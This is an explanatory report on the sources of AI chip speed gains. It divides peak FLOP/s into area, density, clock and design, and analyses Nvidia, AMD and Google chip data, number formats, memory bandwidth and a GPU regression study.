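# What makes AI chips faster: smaller transistors, larger chips or better design, and what this means for automating chip design

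## What an AI accelerator is and what its speed is made of

An AI accelerator is a chip built or adapted for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, which developed from graphics chips, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research institute Epoch AI.

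The usual measure of an accelerator's speed is peak FLOP/s, the most floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) it can do in a second. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can do about 990 trillion per second (990 TFLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic. Chip makers reached such figures by making transistors smaller, putting more silicon into each chip, and finding designs that get more arithmetic out of each transistor. Researchers disagree about which of these mattered most, largely because they measure speed and divide up the credit differently.

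### Transistors, dies and nodes

A transistor is an electrical switch. A few of them wired together make a logic gate, and hundreds or thousands of gates make a circuit that multiplies two numbers. Factories build transistors by the billion on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and then cut the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. The machine that prints the circuits can expose only a limited area at once, so designers who want a larger chip now join several dies in one package.

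A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, labelled in nanometres. The journalist Samuel Moore explains in *The Node Is Nonsense* that the number once stood for two lengths that were about equal: the length of a transistor's gate (the electrode that switches it) and half the distance from one wire to the next. Each generation made both about 30% smaller, so a transistor took about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5) and twice as many fitted on the same silicon.

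The two lengths began to differ in the mid-1990s. Transistors at the 130-nanometre node had 70-nanometre gates. When Intel changed the shape of its transistors at the 22-nanometre node in 2011, the gates were 26 nanometres long, half the wire spacing was 40 nanometres, and the fins of silicon that carry the current were 8 nanometres wide. IEEE Spectrum's *Experts invent a new way to track semiconductor technology* likewise notes that nothing in a 7-nanometre chip is actually that small. Node labels are product names, so squaring the ratio of two labels is not a reliable way to estimate a gain in density.

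Two real distances describe a node better: the smallest spacing between neighbouring gates and the smallest spacing between neighbouring wires. For the 5-nanometre node, an industry roadmap gave 48 and 36 nanometres. Their product, 1,728 square nanometres, approximates the least area a transistor could occupy, and would allow about 580 million transistors per square millimetre. The densest circuit Moore found reported at that node, a block of on-chip memory, held the equivalent of 286 million per square millimetre, and ordinary logic packs less tightly than memory. Density therefore depends partly on what the designer builds. The practical measure for a finished chip is its transistor count divided by its area, but a chip with more memory can look denser even if the technology is the same.

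### Cores, matrix units and number formats

A core is, loosely, a unit that carries out instructions, but the term covers units of different sizes. Nvidia's "CUDA core" is a single arithmetic circuit, and the H100 has 16,896 of them, according to TU Berlin's *GPU Architecture for the Programmer*. Each can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, which count as two operations. The clock is the signal that keeps a chip's circuits in step. *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026) gives the combined speed of these cores as 66 TFLOP/s, which corresponds to a clock of about 1.95 billion cycles a second.

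The H100's 990 TFLOP/s come from different circuits on the same die, called matrix units, which multiply small matrices in one instruction. Nvidia calls its version a tensor core, while Google uses that term for the larger block that contains a matrix unit. Each tensor core on the H100 does about 1,024 operations per cycle, roughly the work of multiplying two 8-by-8 matrices, which takes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 multiplications and about as many additions. The matrix unit of a TPU is a systolic array, a grid of multiply-and-add cells in which each cell passes numbers to its neighbours, so a number fetched once from memory is used in many multiplications. *How to Think About TPUs*, a guide from the developers of Google's JAX software library, puts the array's speed at around 200 trillion multiply-adds per second.

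A number format fixes how many bits represent a number and how the chip uses them. FP32 uses 32 bits, FP16 uses 16, FP8 uses eight and FP4 uses four. Multiplying shorter numbers takes fewer transistors, and fetching them takes less time. Epoch AI gives the rule of thumb that halving the bits doubles the speed. Its earlier study, *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), compared the H100's speed in several formats with its speed in ordinary FP32. The chip was about 7 times as fast in TF32 (a 19-bit format that runs on the matrix units), 15 times as fast in FP16 and 30 times as fast in 8-bit integers. The steps from 7 to 15 and from 15 to 30 fit the rule of thumb. The initial sevenfold gain combines the effects of a shorter format and the matrix units, which this comparison cannot separate. Because a chip's peak speed depends on the format, a comparison of an old chip's FP32 speed with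 a new chip's 8-bit speed may include a factor of 30 that did not come from any change in the transistors.

A higher core count explains little about why a chip is faster, because a new chip can have twice as many cores as the old one for different reasons. The factory may have shrunk the transistors, so that two cores fit where one did before. The designers may have kept the old transistors and used twice as much silicon. Or they may have halved the number of transistors in each core, in which case the chip gains only if each simpler core does more than half the work of an old one. Core counts can also mislead when comparing different products. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has 16,384 CUDA cores, 97% as many as the H100. TU Berlin advises programmers to look instead at cores × clock speed × operations per cycle, together with memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves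 between the chip and its memory.

### Four factors that multiply

A formula without cores in it avoids the ambiguity:

**peak FLOP/s = chip area × transistor density × clock rate × operations per transistor per cycle**

Area times density gives the number of transistors available to the designer, called the transistor budget. Clock rate is the number of cycles per second. Design mainly affects the last factor, which matrix units, shorter number formats and less control circuitry all raise. Engineers use the first three factors to compare chips from different nodes. For instance, *Systolic Array-based Architecture for Low-Bit Integerized Vision Transformers* (2025) assumes throughput is proportional to clock rate times density times die size when it compares its design with others.

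The formula holds for every chip because the last factor is defined as peak speed divided by the other three. Any error in the area, density or clock rate therefore also changes the last factor, where it looks like good or bad design.

Two invented chips show how the accounting works.

| | Old chip | New chip | Ratio | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area (mm²) | 400 | 800 | 2 | 1 |
| Density (million transistors per mm²) | 25 | 100 | 4 | 2 |
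| Clock rate (billion cycles per second) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Operations per million transistors per cycle | 1 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Peak speed (TFLOP/s) | 10 | 640 | 64 | 6 |

The old chip has 400 × 25 million = 10 billion transistors. It does 10,000 operations per cycle and runs at a billion cycles a second, which gives 10 TFLOP/s. The new chip is 64 times as fast.

The share of the extra 630 TFLOP/s credited to design, the last of the four factors, depends on the order of the calculation when the factors are changed one at a time, even though the chips are the same. If area changes first, then density, then design, the speed rises from 10 to 20 to 80 to 640 TFLOP/s, and design appears to add 560 of the 630, or 89%. If design changes first, then density, then area, the speed rises from 10 to 80 to 320 to 640, and design appears to add 70, or 11%.

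Logarithms remove the problem because they turn a product into a sum. A factor's share is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of the total ratio. When the ratios are powers of two, this amounts to counting doublings. Design accounts for three of the six doublings, or half, density for a third, area for a sixth and the clock for none, whatever order the factors are taken in. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), quotes a similar split for the total computation used to train an AI model, which is also a product of factors. About 40% of its growth came from more chips, 27% from faster chips and 33% from longer training runs.

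Log shares divide a speedup among its factors, but they don't show what would have happened without one of them. For example, a company can't use a design with hundreds of matrix units if it lacks the transistors to build them.

### The end of Dennard scaling

Density and clock rate are separate terms in the formula, but they rose together for about three decades because of a pattern that the engineer Robert Dennard described in the 1970s. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), the square of the voltage and the clock rate. If every dimension shrinks to 0.7 of its former size, the capacitance falls to 0.7 of its former value, the voltage can fall by the same factor, and the clock can run about 1.43 times as fast. Each transistor then uses 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or about half, as much power as before. Twice as many transistors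 fit on each square millimetre, so the power per square millimetre stays constant and the chip runs no hotter.

Then the voltage stopped falling in proportion to transistor size, in part because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are switched off. With a constant voltage, the same calculation gives 0.7 × 1 × 1.43, or about 1. Each transistor uses as much power as before, but twice as many fit in the same area, so the heat per square millimetre doubles. It still rises by 40% if the clock rate stays the same.

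Sources differ somewhat on when Dennard scaling ended. Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, write that it slowed sharply from 2007 and had almost stopped by 2012. Norm Jouppi, a chip architect at Google, puts the end at around 2004 and expects power density to keep rising for as long as transistors shrink. Moore's Law, the 1975 forecast by Gordon Moore of Intel that density would double every two years, concerned only the number of transistors, and density kept rising. But designers could no longer count on a faster clock with each node shrink (a move to a newer node with smaller transistors). They used the additional transistors for more cores working in parallel, which Hennessy and Patterson describe as the start of the multicore era. That suited neural networks, whose arithmetic splits easily into parallel pieces. Since then, a node shrink has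 mostly supplied more transistors, and heat limits how many of them can switch at once.

### Peak speed, useful speed, dollars and watts

Peak FLOP/s figures come from manufacturers' specification sheets, and real programs fall short of them. Epoch AI estimated that AI training uses 20% to 70% of the peak, compared with 5% to 20% for common supercomputing work.

Memory is a large part of the reason. *FiDO* (2022), a paper on faster question-answering models, uses the standard "roofline" model, in which actual speed is either the peak FLOP/s or the memory bandwidth multiplied by the operations a program does per byte fetched, whichever is lower. The H100 reads about 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so a program must do 300 operations per byte to reach 990 TFLOP/s. A program that does 100 per byte gets at most 330 TFLOP/s, and doubling the number of matrix units would not make it faster.

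Some groups therefore measure speed on real workloads. InferenceMax, a benchmark described in Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO*, measures how many tokens (fragments of words) a GPU produces per second and how much a million tokens cost. It runs every night because new software can change the speed of the same chip. The two kinds of measure can give very different results. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported that capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through many steps on their own) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold.

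Measures of progress also need to account for price and power. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's H100 cost about six times as much as its P100, released six years earlier in 2016, and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar, which implies that it was about a hundred times faster. The hundredfold gain matters more to a customer who is short of chips, and the seventeenfold gain to one who is short of money. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) therefore tracks speed per unit of memory bandwidth, per dollar and per watt, as well as speed itself.

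Each factor's share also depends on the measure used. If the price of the two invented chips rises in proportion to their area, speed per dollar grows 32-fold while speed grows 64-fold. Area then contributes nothing to the gain, and the share of design rises from 50% to 60%. Much the same holds for speed per watt if a chip of twice the area draws twice the power. A faster clock raises peak speed but usually lowers speed per watt, because it tends to need a higher voltage.

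### How a chip comes about

Work on a new accelerator begins with its architecture, which sets how many matrix units it has, which number formats they handle, how much memory sits near them and how the parts exchange data. These choices largely determine how many operations the chip performs per transistor. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei all design their own chips, and universities also research architecture.

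Engineers then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes the chip's logic and comes before the layout. They don't have to write all of it, because vendors license reusable blocks, as IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* notes. The industry calls these blocks "IP cores", another meaning of "core".

Verification means checking that the design meets its specification. Engineers simulate the chip, run randomised tests and prove some of its properties mathematically. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) treats verification as continuing throughout the design flow, because a fault found at any stage can send engineers back to an earlier one.

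Next, software translates the RTL into a list of logic gates and their connections, a step called logic synthesis. The software uses a library of standard cells from the foundry, the company that will make the chip. Physical design then turns the list into a layout. *AutoEDA* (2025) gives the order of the steps: floorplanning arranges the large blocks, placement gives each gate an exact position, clock-tree synthesis builds the network that distributes the clock signal, and routing draws the wires. Good physical design shortens wires and packs gates more tightly, which can save power and raise the clock rate and density the chip actually reaches. Designers use electronic design automation (EDA) software for this work, and firms such as Synopsys and Cadence do much of the research behind it. After the final checks, the designers release the layout to the factory, a step called tape-out. Mistakes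 found later are expensive to fix.

Foundries manufacture the chips, and one of them, TSMC of Taiwan, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Foundries also do research on new nodes, and therefore on transistor density, as do the companies that supply their tools, above all the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest features. Moore counted three companies still developing the most advanced nodes, Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

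In packaging, the foundry or a specialist contractor joins one or more dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Better packaging allows more silicon per accelerator, and advances by the memory makers raise bandwidth, which is not part of the formula for peak speed. Testing before and after packaging removes faulty parts and establishes the clock rate at which the good ones run reliably.

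### Two questions about the four factors

The factor that contributed most in the past may not be the one where further research would achieve most. Suppose research on transistor density doubled performance three times but took six doublings of cumulative effort, while research on design doubled performance twice and took two doublings of effort. Density then accounts for more of the gain, but design has twice the return per doubling of effort.

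There are two questions, and each needs a stated measure of performance and a stated number format. First, what share of the logarithm of the total gain over a given period came from each of area, density, clock rate and operations per transistor? Second, if the cumulative research effort behind one of these factors doubled from today's level, how many times would performance double?

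## What the records of shipped chips show

Manufacturers publish the peak speed, memory and power of the accelerators they sell, and, for many chips, the area and transistor count. These records show how fast accelerators have improved. They also make it possible to split each new chip's gain among the four factors in the formula for peak speed: area, density, clock rate and operations per transistor.

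### Nvidia's data-centre GPUs since 2007

The longest consistent record covers a single product line, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, by Emanuele Del Sozzo and three co-authors at MIT, collects the specifications of 102 of these GPUs, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. It fits a constant growth rate to each measure, first using only the fastest GPU released each year and then using all the GPUs.

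| Measure | All GPUs: growth per year | All GPUs: doubling time (years) | Fastest each year: growth per year | Fastest each year: doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62% | 1.43 | 69% | 1.32 |
| FP32 speed | 51% | 1.67 | 58% | 1.5 |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 | 30% | 2.66 |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 | 30% | 2.68 |
| Release price | 15% | 5.03 | 23% | 3.39 |
| Rated power | 5% | 15 | 9% | 8.45 |

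At the rates for all GPUs, ten years of growth would multiply FP16 arithmetic speed by about 127 and memory bandwidth by less than 8. Price and power also grew more slowly than speed, so chips now do far more arithmetic per dollar and per watt. The price trend is the least certain of the six, because Nvidia rarely announces prices for these chips and the researchers had to leave about a third of them out of their per-dollar analysis.

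The speeds in the table are for dense arithmetic, in which the chip multiplies every number. Since 2020, Nvidia's matrix units can also skip zeros if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, a feature called structured sparsity. This doubles the theoretical peak speed. Including it raises the growth rate from 62% to 73% a year for FP16 and from 51% to 61% for FP32, which shortens the doubling times to about 1.3 and 1.5 years. Dense speed is the better basis for comparing generations, because sparsity raised the peak only once and helps only if the model's numbers fit the pattern.

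The dense trend contains one-off jumps too. Nvidia added FP16 circuits in 2016 and matrix units in 2017, which together raised FP16 speed roughly tenfold. Older chips could only emulate FP16, so the study uses their FP32 speed instead. The 1.43-year doubling time is therefore an average over a period that includes one very large step, rather than a steady pace.

Epoch AI's 2023 analysis of 47 accelerators found slower progress, with FP32 performance doubling every 2.3 years. According to the MIT researchers, Epoch AI's rates for a later and larger set of chips were 36% a year for FP16 and 28% for FP32, still well below the MIT rates. The researchers give two reasons for the difference. Epoch AI's sample mixes many kinds of chip, some of them little used. Epoch AI also fits separate trends for ordinary cores and matrix units, so neither trend includes the jump from one to the other.

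The MIT researchers pool the two because both kinds of circuit compete for the same silicon. In the B300, for example, Nvidia cut back the circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations need and AI does not. AMD's MI355X, from the same year, is 63 times as fast as the B300 in that format. Pooling works better for a buyer who wants the most AI arithmetic from one chip, but it predicts future gains poorly, because a company can introduce matrix units only once and can take space from 64-bit circuits only until they are gone.

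### What a dollar buys

A 2026 analysis by Epoch AI weighted chips by how many were sold, whereas a trend in specifications counts a rarely sold chip as much as a bestseller. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI divided the combined peak speed of all the chips sold by the total spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars, using data on 24 chip models from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. The MIT study's figure for FP16 speed per dollar, based on release prices since 2007, is similar, at 41% a year.

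Performance per dollar rose by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that includes the B200 and B300. The data cover only twelve quarters and one such change, so they are limited evidence for a long-run trend.

Some of the improvement in performance per dollar came from lower prices for existing chips. Epoch AI's estimate of the H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, so after inflation the same chip offered 25% more performance per dollar. Profit margins also affect comparisons between chips. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but the TPU is priced at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the GB300 at what customers pay Nvidia. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from design.

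To compare chips that use different number formats, Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. This cancels the effect of the format only if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed. On the B300, going from FP8 to FP4 more than triples the speed, from 4,500 to 14,000 TFLOP/s by the MIT study's figures, so the chip scores 36,000 in FP8 and 56,000 in FP4. Epoch AI's estimate that the GB300, a version of the same chip, has about 200 times the performance of the P100 of 2016 depends partly on the higher FP4 score. In FP16 the ratio is closer to 120.

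### From the A100 to Rubin in 16-bit arithmetic

To work out how much of the growth in speed came from smaller transistors, larger chips or better design, we need each chip's area, transistor count and clock rate, which are harder to find than its speed. Epoch AI's hardware database covers more than 180 accelerators, but many entries are incomplete. The next table shows four generations of Nvidia chips and, for comparison, a pair each from AMD and Google. All speeds are for dense arithmetic in 16-bit floating-point formats.

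| Chip | Year | Dies | Total area (mm²) | Transistors (billions) | Clock (GHz) | Speed (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 1 | 826 | 54.2 | 1.41 | 312 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1 | 814 | 80 | 1.83 | 990 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 2 | about 1,600 | 208 | about 1.90 | 2,250 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 2 | about 1,600 | 336 | about 2.38 | 4,000 |
| AMD MI100 | 2020 | 1 | 750 | 25.6 | 1.50 | 185 |
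| AMD MI250X | 2021 | 2 | 1,448 | 58.2 | 1.70 | 383 |
| Google TPU v3 | 2018 | 1 | under 700 | 10 | 0.94 | 123 |
| Google TPU v4 | 2020 | 1 | under 600 | 22 | 1.05 | 275 |

Most of these figures come from the chips' makers. Nvidia gives the transistor counts for the B200 and Rubin, and its product page gives Rubin's speed. The H100's clock rate is for its matrix units, which run slightly slower than its ordinary cores.

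The areas and clock rates of the two newest chips are less certain. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* puts each Rubin die at around 800 mm², close to the largest a lithography machine can print. The B200 also has two dies of about that size. The clock rates come from a Korean blog post, valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2*, and reproduce Nvidia's advertised speeds. For Rubin, the post lists 224 blocks of cores, each doing 32,768 FP4 multiply-adds per cycle at 2.38 GHz. Counting each multiply-add as two operations, that comes to 34.9 PFLOP/s (1 PFLOP/s is 1,000 TFLOP/s), and Nvidia advertises 35. However, the blogger may have calculated the clock rate from the advertised speed. An error in the clock rate would change only how credit is split between clock rate and operations per transistor, not the shares of area and density.

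The shares below are log shares. If a factor fell from one chip to the next, its share is negative and the other shares add up to more than 100%.

| Step | Speedup | Area | Density | Clock | Operations per transistor per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 to H100 | 3.2× | −1% | 35% | 23% | 44% |
| H100 to B200 | 2.3× | 82% | 34% | 5% | −21% |
| B200 to Rubin | 1.8× | 0% | 83% | 39% | −22% |
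| **A100 to Rubin** | **12.8×** | **26%** | **46%** | **21%** | **8%** |
| MI100 to MI250X | 2.1× | 90% | 22% | 17% | −29% |
| TPU v3 to TPU v4 | 2.2× | −19% | 117% | 14% | −12% |

The main source of speedup was different for each of Nvidia's three steps from one chip to the next. Between the A100 and the H100, design contributed the most. Nvidia doubled the number of operations each tensor core does per cycle, while the transistor count rose by only 48%.

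The B200 gained mainly from its second die. TSMC made the chip on a process closely related to the H100's, so it didn't benefit from a full node shrink. Each B200 die does 1,125 TFLOP/s, 14% more than the H100's single die, even though it has 30% more transistors. This comparison doesn't depend on area or clock rate. Density's share of the gain is less certain. A 32% rise in transistor density is a lot for two related processes, and part of it may come from rounding in the area or from a larger proportion of tightly packed memory circuits. If the dies were 850 mm² each, area's share of the gain would rise from 82% to 90%.

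With Rubin, the gain again came from smaller transistors. Nvidia kept two dies of about the same size but moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which fit 62% more transistors on them. A higher clock rate supplied most of the rest. The split depends somewhat on which Blackwell product is the baseline. Nvidia compares Rubin with a version rated at 10 PFLOP/s in FP4, which corresponds to 2,500 TFLOP/s in FP16. Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast as that version, which almost exactly matches the increase in transistors.

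The pairs from AMD and Google fit the same pattern. AMD went from one die to two on a slightly improved process, and area accounts for 90% of the gain. Google moved from a 16-nanometre to a 7-nanometre process with a somewhat smaller die, and density accounts for more than 100% of the gain. Google gives only upper limits for the die areas, but the transistor counts alone support the same conclusion, because transistor count and speed both rose 2.2-fold. In both pairs, as in Nvidia's last two steps, operations per transistor per cycle fell slightly. Six comparisons are too few for a statistical estimate, but regressions on larger sets of GPUs attempt one.

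Starting from the A100 favours transistors over design, because Nvidia had introduced matrix units three years earlier and so the biggest single gain from design falls outside the period. Nvidia's comparison of the K20X of 2012 with the H100 includes that gain, which is one reason the company credits design with far more. The later starting point also gives a slower pace. A 12.8-fold gain in about six years is one doubling every 1.6 to 1.7 years, compared with one every 1.32 years for the fastest chips since 2007.

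### Why the shares are not causes

Nvidia's engineers spent transistors on things that FP16 speed does not measure, such as circuits for FP4, larger on-chip memories and the link between the two dies. A negative share for operations per transistor therefore does not mean that they became worse at their jobs. Some transistors are also unused. The full H100 die has 18,432 ordinary cores, but Nvidia sells it with at most 16,896 switched on. The spares allow it to sell chips with manufacturing defects, which are hard to avoid on such a large die. The spare cores' transistors still count in the total, which makes the design look worse.

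The factors also depend on one another. A newer process often allows a faster clock at the same power, so some or all of Rubin's clock share may belong to the shrink. If all of it does, the shrink accounts for more than Rubin's entire FP16 gain. Similarly, a second die helps only if the designers can connect it to the first well enough for the pair to work as one chip. Nvidia had sold cards with two GPU dies since 2012, but the link between the dies was relatively slow on older models such as the K80. The accounting counts the B200's second die as area, although the fast link that makes it useful came from design and packaging research.

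### The same chips in shorter formats

FP16 was the main training format when Nvidia released the A100, and designers have since concentrated on shorter formats. Comparing the same two chips in other formats changes the result considerably.

| Formats compared, A100 to Rubin | Speedup | Area | Density | Clock | Operations per transistor per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit on both | 12.8× | 26% | 46% | 21% | 8% |
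| 8-bit on both | 28× | 20% | 35% | 16% | 30% |
| Lowest floating-point format of each (FP16, then FP4) | 112× | 14% | 25% | 11% | 50% |

The last row compares 312 TFLOP/s in FP16 with 35,000 in FP4. Design's share rises from 8% to 50%, although the silicon is the same. Nvidia also advertises 50,000 TFLOP/s for Rubin in FP4, but its product page marks that figure as sparse. With that figure, the speedup would be 160-fold and design's share would be 54%.

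Much of the extra speed in the last row comes from doing a different, less precise calculation. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so an FP4 multiplication is much less precise than an FP16 one, and developers can use it only where the model still works well enough with the lower precision. The trend also can't continue for long, because few bits are left to remove. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* makes this objection to "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, which uses each generation's lowest-precision format and gives growth of 138% a year.

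The 8-bit row is harder to dismiss, because both chips handle numbers of the same length. (The A100's are integers, as it has no FP8.) Design still accounts for 30% of the gain, and nearly all of the design improvement since the H100 came with Rubin. A chip should normally be twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16, but Rubin is 4.4 times as fast (17,500 TFLOP/s against 4,000). From the B200 to Rubin, operations per transistor per cycle fell by 12% in FP16 and rose by 92% in FP8. Nvidia says that Rubin "doubles the Tensor Core throughput per clock", but judging by its specifications, this is true only of the short formats.

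The finding that recent gains came almost entirely from more transistors and faster clocks holds only for FP16, a format that Nvidia has stopped favouring. Rubin's design gave a large gain to customers who train in FP8 but none to those who need 16 bits. For the period as a whole, a fair estimate of design's share is between 8% (first row) and 30% (second row). The 50% figure is reasonable only if an FP4 operation counts as equal to an FP16 one.

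### Memory and delivered speed

In the MIT data, FP16 speed per unit of memory bandwidth rose by 32.5% a year, despite a major advance in memory. In 2016 Nvidia began to use high-bandwidth memory, which has a very wide connection to the die. The best bandwidth rose from 333 to 732 billion bytes a second in one generation, and has since grown by about 27% a year for chips with this kind of memory. Bandwidth still fell behind FP16 speed because matrix units arrived in 2017.

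The H100 needs 300 operations per byte to reach its FP16 peak, or about 600 for each number it fetches. The figure per number is the same in 8-bit formats because the shorter format doubles both the arithmetic and the numbers that arrive per second. Rubin reads 19.2 trillion bytes a second according to Nvidia's product page, or up to 22 trillion according to its technical posts. At the lower rate, Rubin needs about 420 operations per number in FP16 and 910 in FP8 or FP4. Relative to arithmetic, memory has therefore caught up somewhat in 16-bit work but fallen further behind in the formats that Nvidia now promotes.

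How much this matters depends on the task. During training, a chip can use each number it fetches from memory many times. When a model generates an answer one token at a time, the chip has to fetch the model's weights again for each token, and it does little arithmetic with them unless it serves many users at once. Nvidia describes this phase as limited by the memory system. For such work, Rubin's speedup over Blackwell is better estimated from its bandwidth, which is 2.4 to 2.8 times as high, than from its FP4 speed, which is 3.5 times as high.

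Other parts of a chip can hold back its matrix units as well. Language models repeatedly apply a function called softmax, which turns a list of scores into weights that add up to one. Softmax needs exponentials, which the matrix units can't compute, so as the matrix units get faster, the chip spends a larger share of its time on softmax. Nvidia doubled the rate of exponentials in FP32 and quadrupled it in 16-bit formats between the first Blackwell chips and Rubin. Peak FLOP/s doesn't reflect the time spent on softmax or the faster exponentials. It also assumes the boost clock, a speed the chip can sustain only briefly before it exceeds its rated power and has to slow down.

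Delivered speed can also grow faster than peak speed. Nvidia claims that a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs on one large language model, and projects that Rubin can train another model with a quarter as many GPUs. Both gains exceed the 3.5-fold rise in peak FP4 speed. They come from the whole system, including its processors, network and software, so they cannot be divided among the four factors in the formula for a single chip. Both figures are also Nvidia's own, and the company says they may change. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* notes that independent tests on different models and software are still needed.

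## Statistical models of GPU performance

A regression can use far more chips than a few one-to-one comparisons can. It finds the combination of features, such as core count and clock rate, that best predicts speed across a dataset. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, 2022) fits a regression to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Most are ordinary graphics chips rather than AI accelerators. The model predicts peak FP32 speed on the ordinary cores, so it leaves out matrix units and shorter number formats.

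Hobbhahn and Besiroglu conclude that core count and transistor size explain almost all the progress in GPU performance. In their model, additional cores account for about 80% of the growth and smaller transistors for 20%. This split understates the effect of smaller transistors, because they also made room for most of the additional cores.

### How 21 features became two

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu started with 21 features that might predict a GPU's speed. They dropped five that correlated weakly with speed and seven that did not change consistently over time. They then removed three because they saw no separate causal role for them. That left the number of cores, the process size (the node label in nanometres), the clock rate, and the size, clock rate and bandwidth of the memory.

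One of the last three variables the researchers dropped was transistor count, which they considered a downstream effect of smaller transistors. But core count is further downstream, since designers make cores out of transistors. If they had kept transistor count and dropped core count, the same data would have supported a different conclusion.

To choose among the six, they compared models on two statistics. R-squared is the share of the variation in the logarithm of speed that a model accounts for. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) falls as the fit improves but includes a penalty for each extra feature, so a lower value is better.

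| Features in the model | R-squared | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | 0.475 | 1,343 |
| Process size | 0.508 | 2,708 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.802 | 755 |
| Cores | 0.936 | −1,281 |
| Cores, clock rate | 0.947 | −1,218 |
| Cores, clock rate, process size | 0.947 | −1,211 |
| **Cores, process size (chosen)** | **0.950** | **−1,753** |
| All six | 0.968 | −1,665 |

A model using only the number of cores does nearly as well as one using the chosen pair of variables. The pair has the best BIC, but the comparison is biased against models that include clock rate. BIC grows with the number of chips, and only about half the GPUs had a recorded clock rate, so such a model would score worse even if it fitted each chip equally well.

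The two models with an R-squared of 0.947 make a better comparison, since both use the clock rate. Adding process size to cores and clock rate leaves R-squared unchanged and worsens the BIC by 7, about the penalty for one useless feature in a sample of a thousand chips. So if you already know a GPU's core count and clock rate, adding its process size doesn't improve a prediction of its speed. This is expected, because an ordinary core does two operations per cycle whatever the process. In the chosen model, process size is probably a proxy for the clock rate, which tends to be higher on newer processes.

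### What the coefficients credit

The fitted equation is:

**log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size)**

The coefficients work as exponents, so doubling the cores multiplies the predicted speed by 2^0.919, or 1.89. Halving the process size while keeping the same number of cores multiplies it by 2^0.397, or 1.32. For the H100, which was released after the period the data cover and has 16,896 cores on a 4-nanometre process, the equation predicts about 52 TFLOP/s, about a fifth below the actual figure of 66.

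We can divide the growth over time among the features by multiplying each feature's coefficient by its yearly trend. The logarithm of the core count rose by 0.1113 a year (29% more cores), and the logarithm of process size fell by 0.0633 a year (a 14% reduction).

- Cores: 0.919 × 0.1113 = 0.102 a year, or 80% of the total.
- Process size: 0.397 × 0.0633 = 0.025 a year, or 20% of the total.

The sum, 0.127, means that speed doubles every 2.4 years. This is close to the doubling time of 2.34 years measured directly in the same data, and to the 2.31 years that Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found for 470 GPUs. It is longer than the 1.67 years in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, which covers only data-centre GPUs.

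The R-squared of 0.95 covers differences among all the GPUs, including those between cheap and expensive models of the same year, so it does not mean that the two features explain 95% of progress. Time accounts for only 41% of the variation in core counts. Nvidia's Kepler generation of 2012, for instance, ranged from a die with 384 cores to one with 2,880, all on the same 28-nanometre process. The larger die had more cores mainly because it measured 561 mm² instead of 118. The estimated effect of cores therefore comes largely from comparing small chips with large ones, which can't show how a chip of a given size came to hold more cores ten years later.

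### Cores and shrinking transistors are hard to separate

Statisticians call an overlap between predictors collinearity. If every new GPU had twice as many cores and transistors half as long as the previous one, a regression could not separate the effects of the two changes. Core count and process size overlap only partially (the correlation between their logarithms is −0.64), and with nearly 2,000 chips the regression can estimate both coefficients quite precisely.

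The split of credit between process size and cores still depends heavily on which features are in the model. The published correlations and trends suggest that a regression on process size alone would have given an exponent of roughly −1.9 instead of −0.397, so halving the process size would go with a nearly fourfold rise in speed. Process size would then account for about 95% of the growth in speed over time. A regression on cores alone would attribute about 89% of that growth to cores.

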